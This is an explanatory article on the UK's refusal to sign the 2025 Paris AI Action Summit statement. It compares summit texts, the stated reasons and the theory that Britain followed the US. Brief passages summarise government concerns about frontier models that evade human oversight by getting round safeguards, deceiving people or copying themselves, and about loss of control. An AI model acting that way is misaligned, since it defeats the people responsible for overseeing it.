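# Why the UK declined to sign the Paris AI Action Summit declaration

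## The summit, the statement and the missing signatures

On 11 February 2025 the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing text of the AI Action Summit, a two-day international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India chaired in Paris. The text, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is often called the Paris declaration. About 60 countries, including China, backed it. The United States also declined to sign. British officials said the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, while others suspected that the government was trying to stay close to Washington. The refusal stood out because Britain had started this series of summits.

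### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain convened the first meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The meeting focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The week before, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body to test advanced models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

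South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and, as the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes* records, agreed to link publicly funded testing bodies like Britain's. A larger group of ministers then signed a statement on the "severe risks" that advanced AI could pose. Britain signed both texts. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the same summit.

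France replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title. In practice, "action" meant adoption and investment, as Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *France's AI Action Summit*. The summit's five themes were public-interest AI, jobs, innovation and culture, global governance, and trust in AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department. Safety, which had been the whole programme at Bletchley, was now only part of the trust theme. France also invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30. Caroli thought the larger guest list made consensus much harder to reach but served the French aim of drawing money into the country's AI sector, for which France announced investment pledges of more than €109 billion.

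### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs and takes up about two pages. After an opening on the UN's development goals and the needs of poorer countries, the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without market concentration;
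- uses of AI that improve work and support sustainable growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- closer international cooperation on governance.

The declaration also describes three practical initiatives. Nine countries (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India) launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to fund and coordinate shared resources such as data, computing power, audits and openly available models. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track how much power AI consumes, and noted that no earlier summit had discussed the subject. They also backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects workplaces, training and working conditions.

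In the statement's paragraph on governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" covering safety, development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two UN projects from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly had adopted in 2024. They wanted existing efforts to complement one another and avoid duplication, but did not say how to divide the work between the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies.

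The Council of the European Union's copy of the *Statement* (2025) is an earlier draft, which went to national delegations on Friday 7 February. In it, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In Tuesday's version, they only took note of discussions in other forums. The two versions otherwise differ only in the number of participating countries, which the draft left blank, and in two extra footnotes. The wording was therefore almost settled before the summit opened, and the one late change of substance, whoever asked for it, made the governance passage slightly vaguer.

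The statement's paragraph on trust and safety is about 70 words long. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation) and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not use the terms "frontier AI" or "national security", or refer to catastrophic harm. A footnote restricts the whole text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so military AI was deliberately excluded, as it had been at the summits Britain hosted.

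Signing committed a country to very little. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the notice that member states had approved the EU's endorsement, carries the label "NBI", for non-binding instrument. Signatories took on no duty to legislate, spend money, meet a deadline or report on progress. Signing also did not bring membership of the public-interest platform. Italy signed but formally noted that it would decide about the platform later because "there are not enough details about it available to date". Politically, signatories went on record as supporting the six priorities, the two UN projects, and further work on disinformation and transparency. Refusing therefore seems to have spared Britain no practical burden, though Britain also gave up little of substance.

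### 11 February 2025

Keir Starmer, the prime minister, chose not to attend, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, went to Paris in his place. On Monday 10 February, after American objections to the wording had become public, Kyle told Politico that the UK "was in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

On Tuesday the leaders gathered at the Grand Palais, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The summit closed in the early afternoon. The British decision first emerged when the UK was missing from the list of signatories. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), a Pakistani newspaper report last updated at 12:34 London time, noted that neither country had signed or immediately given a reason. The Élysée, the French president's office, said more countries might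 still join in the hours after the event. A later version, Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, added a comment from Starmer's spokesperson that discussions were ongoing and that Britain was joining other initiatives.

At 13:54 the Press Association, the British news agency, had not yet confirmed that the UK had refused to sign. Its report, published by LBC as *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025), quoted Downing Street declining to comment on "live" discussions, though the prime minister's official spokesman said the government would only ever sign initiatives in the national interest. The agency confirmed the refusal at 16:54, in a report LBC published as *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). By then Number 10 was openly defending the refusal, citing concerns about governance and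 national security, and denying any link to the American decision.

British officials may have spent those three hours bargaining over a late signature, which the open list made possible, or they may have already decided not to sign but not yet worked out how to explain it. Kyle's remark on Monday fits the first explanation a little better, but the reports do not show which is correct.

### Who signed, and who else did not

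Press reports give the number of signatories as 58, 60 or 61, and some of the confusion began with the Élysée's release of 11 February. It numbers the states from 1 to 58 but lists Estonia twice, on lines 15 and 16, so the true figure was 57. Fifteen organisations follow, including the UN, the European Commission, the Paris university Sciences Po, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the second Estonia and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, and lists the EU and the African Union Commission below them. Those 60 entries are probably the source of the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A later list has 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and Britain does not appear on any of the three lists.

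| Text | Date | Signatories | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries in first reports, 61 in a later list, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |

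Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, six are missing from every version of the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. The United Arab Emirates is in the first release but not in the later list of 61. News reports on the day documented a decision not to sign only for the UK and the US. The other four governments may have objected, sent nobody with authority to sign, or not replied in time. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows that all four had signed the earlier ministerial statement in Seoul.

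Ten countries signed the smaller Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All but the UK and the US also signed in Paris. Britain's usual security partners were split. Australia and Canada signed the Paris declaration, as did New Zealand, which had signed the ministerial text in Seoul, and only the United States did not.

### The agreements Britain did sign

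The government insisted that it had not walked away from the whole summit. On the day, it told the BBC that it had signed other agreements in Paris, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 7 March, Feryal Clark (2025), a minister in the technology department, also mentioned an agreement on AI's impact on the workforce, but did not name the documents.

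Starmer's spokesperson identified the sustainability agreement as the summit's coalition for sustainable AI. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union lead the coalition, which brings companies, researchers and governments together to study and reduce AI's environmental impact. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners and ten supporting governments: Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Korea, Morocco, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most countries that signed the Paris statement did not back the coalition. Britain's support for it makes it very unlikely that the word "sustainable" was what Britain disliked in the statement.

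The cybersecurity document is probably *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis that ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, published for the summit. Agencies from 18 other countries also signed it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but no American agency did. The analysis covers ways of attacking an AI system, such as corrupting its training data, extracting confidential information from it, or feeding it inputs that make it malfunction. Its recommendations include closer contact between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes. The agencies chose to focus on protecting AI systems from attack and only briefly discussed the use of AI to attack others, so the document covers only part of what a government might mean by AI and national security.

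The workforce agreement is harder to identify. It may be the Network of Observatories on AI and Work, which the signatories of the Paris statement endorsed. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, leads the network jointly with the French government and the OECD. The French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the programme of a conference in Paris on 10 February, lists a British official, Sarah Darrall of the technology department, in the session on AI observatories, where she was due to present an international survey of workers. That suggests British involvement but doesn't show that Britain signed anything. Another candidate is the "Pledge for a trustworthy AI in the world of work", which sounds more like something a government could sign. The same programme set aside half an hour for statements supporting it. When Baroness Twycross (2025), another minister, wrote to a member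 of the House of Lords about the refusal that July, she mentioned only the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

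## The government's explanation: unclear on governance, weak on national security

The British government said it refused to sign because the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on the global governance of AI and did not deal properly with the threat AI poses to national security. Ministers were still giving these reasons five months later.

Ministers never developed these phrases into a full argument, but a reasonable one is easy to construct. Britain had started the summits to get governments to confront the dangers of frontier AI. Ministers at the Seoul summit had planned to draw up proposals on the most severe of these in time for the Paris meeting. The Paris declaration omitted those dangers and the state institutes that test for them, and called for more discussion of how to govern AI. Because the declaration was not binding, signing it would have amounted to endorsing a retreat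 from the agenda Britain had set.

### How the wording changed

At lunchtime on 11 February, Downing Street said in general terms that Britain signs what is in its national interest. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper drawing on the BBC's reporting, it also said that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration, but it did not say which parts.

That afternoon, a government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Number 10 added, in remarks that LBC published, that the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security".

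That last phrase is a different complaint, because a text can be too thin without conflicting with British policy. Neither of the two reasons concerned opportunity, a word the government mostly used to mean the economic benefits of AI, as in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its main plan for the technology. The spokesman did not explain which passage would have limited those benefits.

By evening the explanation had become vaguer again. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). The next morning Alex Norris, the communities minister, told Sky News that the government decides according to "what's best for the British people" (LBC, 2025, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*). Norris had no responsibility for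 AI and was probably working from a briefing note, so his answer is weak evidence about the negotiations.

The government told Parliament slightly more. On 12 February a member of the Lords asked what the government made of the declaration and whether it would suggest amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied in writing two weeks later, repeating the two reasons almost word for word without mentioning amendments. Clark came closest to describing a negotiation when she answered a different question on 7 March. She wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but that the parties could not agree on every part. She did not mention the complaint about governance or the "harder questions".

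The government said both that the declaration was inadequate because of what it left out and that it contained something Britain could not accept. Both may be true, since a country can ask for an addition, fail to get it and describe the result as a failure to agree. But only the claim about omissions can be checked against the text.

### Who would do what on governance

The complaint about governance accurately describes the declaration, which assigns no task to any existing international body. Its final paragraph lists four events at which to follow up on the commitments: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. It does not specify what any of them should take up, and it omits the next summit in the Paris series, which India was to host.

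The Paris signatories also promised to avoid duplication while backing a new UN scientific panel on AI, although a comparable scientific exercise already existed. The Seoul ministers had welcomed an interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and expected the final version before the Paris summit. The Paris signatories did not mention that report or explain how the panel would relate to it.

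Some of the missing detail may have been in a separate document. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months before the summit. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed to find points of consensus and map the "fields and needs" of AI governance. Such a map is useful preparation for dividing up the work, but it does not decide who does what, and the leaders' final text does not refer to it.

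Britain had already signed texts with the same fault, which weakens the governance complaint as a reason for refusing. At Bletchley, countries agreed to act "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", without choosing among them. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders promised to work through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, again without dividing the work among them.

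The earlier summits did produce more clarity about the testing of AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from Bletchley, records that ten countries, the EU and ten AI industry organisations accepted the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing. In Seoul, ministers recognised governments' role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluations. Their safety institutes would share test data and work on common guidelines, and developers had a "particular responsibility" for the safety of what they built. The Paris statement contains nothing like this. British ministers did not say what they meant by "practical clarity". If they meant clarity about who tests frontier models, the government had a point. If they meant a division of labour among international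 organisations, Britain was holding France to a standard it had not applied to its own summit.

### National security

The complaint about security is better supported. The Paris statement describes only one security risk with any precision, the risk to "information integrity", while the earlier texts covered much more.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) |
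|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A special concern | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biological or chemical weapons | "Biotechnology" a special concern | Both, including help to non-state groups | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, including deception and self-replication | Not mentioned |
| Disinformation | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as "information integrity" |
| Safety testing of frontier models | Yes | Yes, with shared test data and guidelines | Not mentioned |
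| Thresholds for severe risk | Not mentioned | Proposals planned before Paris | Not mentioned |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do, which made the risks of misuse and loss of control hard to predict.

Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific. It covers models that could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

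The ministers planned to identify thresholds for these risks, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. To set a threshold, governments would have to define the dangerous capability, measure how far a model has it with the safeguards off, and judge what protection is enough. The ministers described having proposals ready before the Paris summit as an "ambition", but the UK government put it more firmly at the time, saying that countries had "signed up to developing proposals". In Paris the leaders neither presented any thresholds nor explained their absence, dropping the most concrete piece of work that governments had taken on at the earlier summits.

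France could have replied that a footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, and that national security had been outside the scope of Britain's own summits too. That defense works only if "national security" means military and intelligence uses. A terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen, or a criminal who uses one to break into a hospital's computers, is misusing a civilian product. The Seoul ministers addressed chemical and biological weapons while considering only "commercially or publicly available" models, so a text about civilian AI could clearly have covered such threats. The British spokesperson's phrase, the challenge that AI poses to national security, also fits these threats better than it fits military uses.

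The government never gave an example of a "harder question". *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, a Sky News article (Carroll, 2025), takes its examples from Carsten Jung, head of AI at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. Jung listed AI that helps hackers break into computer systems, AI agents that "run wild" on the internet, and AI that helps terrorists make bioweapons. His interpretation is sensible and closely matches the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but it did not come from the government.

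### The leaked draft

A draft of the statement dated 30 January provides more evidence about the negotiations. *Leaked*, an article published by the AI news publication Transformer the week before the summit, reproduces it in full. The final statement differs from the draft only in the number of participating countries, the paragraph numbers, the footnotes and the list of signatories. The passages on governance, trust and safety did not change during the twelve days of diplomacy after the draft.

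Even the footnotes may not have been new. Transformer's copy has none, but the copy of the final text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has none either, so footnotes evidently get lost when people republish the document. The civil-use footnote was in place by 7 February, when the Council of the European Union circulated its copy.

The January draft already has the vaguer governance wording that appears in the final text in place of the Council copy's mapping sentence. Either negotiators added the mapping sentence after that draft and then removed it, or the Council circulated wording from an older draft. If negotiators did add and remove it, the text was still open to small changes in the last few days.

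Larger changes would have been difficult by then. The Council of the European Union opened its approval procedure on 5 February, and all the member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. Adding a paragraph on biological weapons after that would probably have meant asking 27 governments to reconsider a text they had just approved. When Peter Kyle spoke of negotiations on 10 February, little was left to negotiate except whether Britain would sign.

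The two versions match, which rules out the possibility that France inserted something objectionable at the last minute. If Britain asked for more on governance or security after 30 January, it got nothing. British officials may have made their case then and lost, or they may have made it earlier, while the January draft was taking shape. Clark's answer of 7 March fits either possibility. So does the attitude of the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, who according to Transformer had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. She would have resisted a British request for language on those risks. But no British draft or list of amendments is public, so the idea that Britain made a request at all is an inference from one sentence by a junior minister.

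### Campaigners who agreed about the text

Others outside the government also found the statement empty. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" before any government had refused to sign. Miotti was mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the "global security risks" that would come with it. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained only platitudes and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Bradley also thought that Britain should consider declining to sign if the Americans did, so these comments support more than one explanation of Britain's refusal.

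The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, went further and urged countries not to sign, as CSIS noted. Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said after the summit that the declaration was weak and did not address security threats, and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Sky News that the only method offered for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless".

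These campaigners had wanted strong safety commitments and had no evident reason to protect British ministers, so their agreement makes the official description of the text more credible. It is weaker evidence of the government's motive. Tegmark was not in the negotiations, and the claim about why countries refused cannot easily cover the United States, whose vice-president had warned against too much regulation that morning. The campaigners also wanted much more than the British government had publicly requested. Ministers said they agreed with much of the declaration, but neither Miotti nor Russell described it that way.

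Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, gave Davies a more ordinary explanation for the weakness. When this many countries draft a text together, they tend to settle on the little they all accept, and the result is often platitudes. Governments know this when they join such talks, and most sign anyway.

### Which words did Britain object to?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. If Britain objected to what the text lacked, that would partly explain the difficulty, since there would be no offending sentence to find. But that explanation does not fit Clark's reference to "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", or Number 10's claim that the text failed to reflect British policy positions.

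Much of the distinctive language in the Paris statement was already in the Seoul Declaration, which Britain signed under the previous, Conservative government. Leaders in Seoul endorsed inclusivity, environmental sustainability, gender and linguistic diversity, the UN's development goals and the closing of digital divides. That makes this language a somewhat less likely reason for Britain's refusal to sign in Paris. The Labour government may have viewed it differently, but no Labour minister objected to it in public.

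The remaining items that are new or stronger in the Paris text are a focus on open AI models, the aim of avoiding market concentration, and firmer support for the two UN projects. Open models raise an obvious security concern, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Market concentration might conceivably come under "opportunity". Either could have been the UK's objection, but ministers mentioned neither. The statement also supports open models only "in compliance with countries frameworks", which let each government set its own rules.

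It is also unclear why a declaration with so little substance should have been impossible to sign. Most of the countries that had joined Britain in the Seoul statement on weapons and loss of control still signed in Paris. Britain could have done the same and recorded its security concerns in a separate statement. The best defence of refusing is that Britain, having started the summit series, had a special reason not to endorse its change of direction. Ministers did not make that defence, perhaps because it would have meant openly criticising France, which they kept calling a very close partner.

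Members of the House of Lords tried several times to get a clearer answer. On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" and moved on to praising the AI Security Institute. No copy of the letter appears to be among the papers that ministers deposit in Parliament. Vallance had not promised to deposit one, so he may have sent it to Kramer privately or not sent it at all.

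The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked again in the Lords on 7 July, during questions about AI and the news media. Baroness Twycross, answering for the government, also promised a letter, and this one is public. Dated 24 July, it repeats the two reasons in the wording of February. It adds that security "remains a vital part of AI's future" and that British legislation on AI would have to fit a wider international approach to AI security. The letter does not identify any passage that Britain had wanted to add, change or remove, so if officials had drawn up the precise details for Kramer by then, Twycross did not use them. She was the minister for gambling and heritage, in a different department from Vallance, and may have received only the standard text.

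## The rival explanation: keeping close to the United States

The main alternative explanation is that Britain declined to sign because the United States declined. Preserving the alliance looked like a simpler motive to anyone who doubted the official reasons.

The strong version of this claim is that Britain would have signed if the United States had. A weaker version is that ministers already disliked the text, and the American refusal made it easier to turn down. The weaker version is more plausible because it is compatible with everything the government said about governance and national security, but that also makes it much harder to test.

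### What the Americans objected to

The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that the US declined to explain its decision. The best evidence of its position comes from Vance's speech and a few press reports.

Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could destroy the AI industry while it was still young. He added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He named two EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. In *Expert Comment*, an analysis from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought that he probably had Britain's Online Safety Act in mind too. If so, British ministers had reason to think the warning was also meant for them.

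He also warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". The Press Association, in a report published by LBC, interpreted this as a call not to work with China. China backed the Paris statement, and that alone may have deterred the Americans from signing, although the previous US administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

Parts of Vance's speech were close to what the signatories had agreed. He wanted AI to raise wages and create jobs, and he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. The signatories also wanted AI to improve work, and they opposed market concentration. Tasioulas and colleagues saw more conflict over bias and energy. Vance wanted AI "free from ideological bias", which some people might see as conflicting with the statement's call for inclusive AI. He also wanted much more energy for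 AI, which could conflict with the aim of making it sustainable.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times from the first day of the summit. According to that report, the US had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its prospects), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that many people suspected the US also objected to the language on diversity and inclusion.

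If The Times was right, the Americans got one of their three demands. The signatories kept the passages on the environment and the UN but did not mention existential risk. The omission may not have been a concession to the Americans, since France's chief organiser had dismissed such risks as science fiction.

The American objections differ from the British ones and partly contradict them. Britain complained that the text had too little about security threats, while the US reportedly wanted the most extreme threats left out. Britain also joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of environmental language. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

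The difference between the British and American public reasons counts against the theory that Britain adopted the American view of the text, but less strongly against the theory that it followed the American decision not to sign. A government that wanted to stay close to Washington without sounding like Vance to its own voters and to France would have looked for different reasons to give in public.

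### Why Britain might have followed

Trade is the most obvious motive. On 10 February, the first day of the summit, President Trump ordered 25% tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, with no exemption for Britain. Starmer visited the White House on 27 February. Signing a text that the Americans reportedly disliked might have irritated them slightly at a bad time. The statement had so little substance that Britain would have gained almost nothing by signing, so even that small risk could outweigh the benefit. Its lack of substance therefore supports this explanation as much as it supports the official one.

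But Canada, Australia and Japan faced the same tariffs and signed. Refusing did not win Britain an exemption either, and the tariffs took effect on British metal in March. Ministers may still have hoped for goodwill, and Britain may have expected more from Washington than Canada did. The timing shows that ministers had a motive, but not that they acted on it.

An unnamed Labour MP gave a different reason in the Guardian. The MP thought Britain had little choice but to follow the US, and feared that American AI companies would stop working with the UK's AI Safety Institute if they saw Britain as too restrictive. The institute relied on companies to let it test their models, and most of the leading companies were American. Without their cooperation, Britain would have lost much of its influence over AI safety. On this argument, a government that cared about safety might refuse to sign a weak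 safety declaration to protect its own testing programme.

The dependence was real, but it is hard to see why this statement would have put it at risk. It placed no duties on companies, and Hugging Face, an American company, appeared on the French list of supporters. The MP's worry makes more sense as an objection to legislation. By late 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was making that objection, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). So a cabinet minister did raise the fear of losing access, but he was talking about a binding law and serving under a different prime minister.

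Before the summit began, at least one person with a background in British AI policy had recommended following the US. Herbie Bradley, the former AI Safety Institute employee who had called the leaked draft platitudes, told Transformer that signing something similar would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if it declined, "the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". Bradley no longer worked for the government, and nothing links the advice to the ministers who made the decision. Bradley's comments do show that a person could favour following the US while also thinking the text was bad.

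Tasioulas and colleagues wrote that the refusal appeared to come from both "strategic alignment with the US" and an older British preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. The second motive explains how the two governments could have reached the same decision without either following the other. It also fits Number 10's unexplained remark about "opportunity". Vance talked about opportunity too, but Britain had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a month before his speech, so it need not have taken the idea from him.

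Still, it is unclear what a government that favours light regulation would have objected to in the statement, since the signatories did not promise to regulate anything. Britain's most specific complaints were that the text was too vague and too weak on security, neither of which suggests a fear of over-regulation. Tasioulas and colleagues offered their reading in a single sentence and cited no evidence from inside the government, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

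### The denials

The government denied the connection on the day. "This isn't about the US," a Number 10 spokesman said, according to LBC. "This is about our own national interest, ensuring the balance between opportunity and security." Starmer's spokesperson also said Number 10 was not aware of the American reasons or position, and a government source denied that Britain was trying to curry favour with Washington, the Guardian reported.

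The denial of any knowledge is the least convincing of these. Transformer had predicted the week before that the US was unlikely to sign, the American objections were in the press by Monday, and Britain was negotiating over the same document. The spokesperson may have meant only that the US had not formally given its reasons, which was true. If the spokesperson meant that British officials had no idea what the Americans thought, that would be very hard to believe.

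The other two denials are more credible but rule out less. Governments rarely admit to following an ally, so a denial was likely whether or not it was true. The wording is also consistent with the weak version of the theory, because staying on good terms with the US can be part of the "national interest". No spokesperson said whether Britain would have signed if the US had, which would distinguish the two versions of the theory.

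### Four texts compared

Later declarations offer a rough test of the two explanations. If Britain simply follows Washington, it should sign the same texts as the United States. If ministers meant what they said in February 2025, Britain should sign texts that are specific about governance and security and refuse vague ones.

| Text | UK | US | How concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Low: broad priorities, nothing on testing frontier AI |
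| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Low: voluntary, mostly about spreading AI's benefits |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not at launch | Not at launch | Medium: asks for mandatory testing and a possible international body, but signatories take on no duties |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not on the first list, but on a list published the next day | No | Higher: specific commitments on testing, shutdown and incident reports, but no deadlines or shared risk limits |

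The New Delhi Declaration, issued at the next summit, fits poorly with the official explanation. Britain endorsed it even though it was less strict about frontier AI than a government with Britain's stated concerns would have wanted. Ministers may have felt they had made their point in Paris and had nothing to gain by repeating it in India. The simpler reading is that Britain was willing to accept a vague text once the United States accepted it too.

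The Call for Control also seems at first to support the American explanation. Finland and Norway led it, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes a dangerous level of capability. Britain had found this kind of detail missing in Paris. Yet *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed and that the government was under pressure to do so.

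Britain's absence from the call is weaker evidence of American influence than it might seem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists China, France, Japan and India among the other countries that did not sign, and it is implausible that all of them were following Trump. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He may have wanted to avoid commitments that could limit him in those negotiations. The call stayed open to new signatures, but Britain does not appear to have signed it.

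Seven weeks later, Britain signed an international AI declaration without the US. The declaration, known as the Paris Call, came out of an online meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, which had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It notes that the list was still open and "being updated". The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published the next morning, lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

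The evidence for the British signature is a list from the Dutch government, which is a good source because it signed the text itself. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the official summary of Burnham's part in the meeting, does not mention signing. It records him stressing the risks of AI, the need for international cooperation and the expertise of the AI Security Institute. These points are a fair indication of why he would have signed, though he did not give them as reasons.

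The absence of a US signature was probably deliberate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The contents of the Paris Call also closely match the British complaints of February 2025. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and the companies that signed committed to being able to shut their models down, even during training. Developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. But it is clearly more specific about security than the 2025 statement.

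The American explanation fits three of the four texts, and the official one fits two. Four cases are too few for that difference to mean much, and two countries can make the same choice because their interests are alike. Britain and the US host most of the leading frontier AI companies, as RUSI's commentary points out, so both might hesitate over mandatory testing without consulting each other. Britain has also signed at least one such text, the Paris Call, without the US.

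### Splits under Starmer

It is not conclusive evidence of what Starmer's government was thinking, however, because Burnham made the decision and AI had advanced a great deal by then. The better counterexamples come from Starmer's time in office. At the Paris summit, Britain backed the coalition for sustainable AI, and its National Cyber Security Centre signed the French analysis of cyber risks. The US government did neither. In February 2026, Britain also supported a declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, that the US declined to sign.

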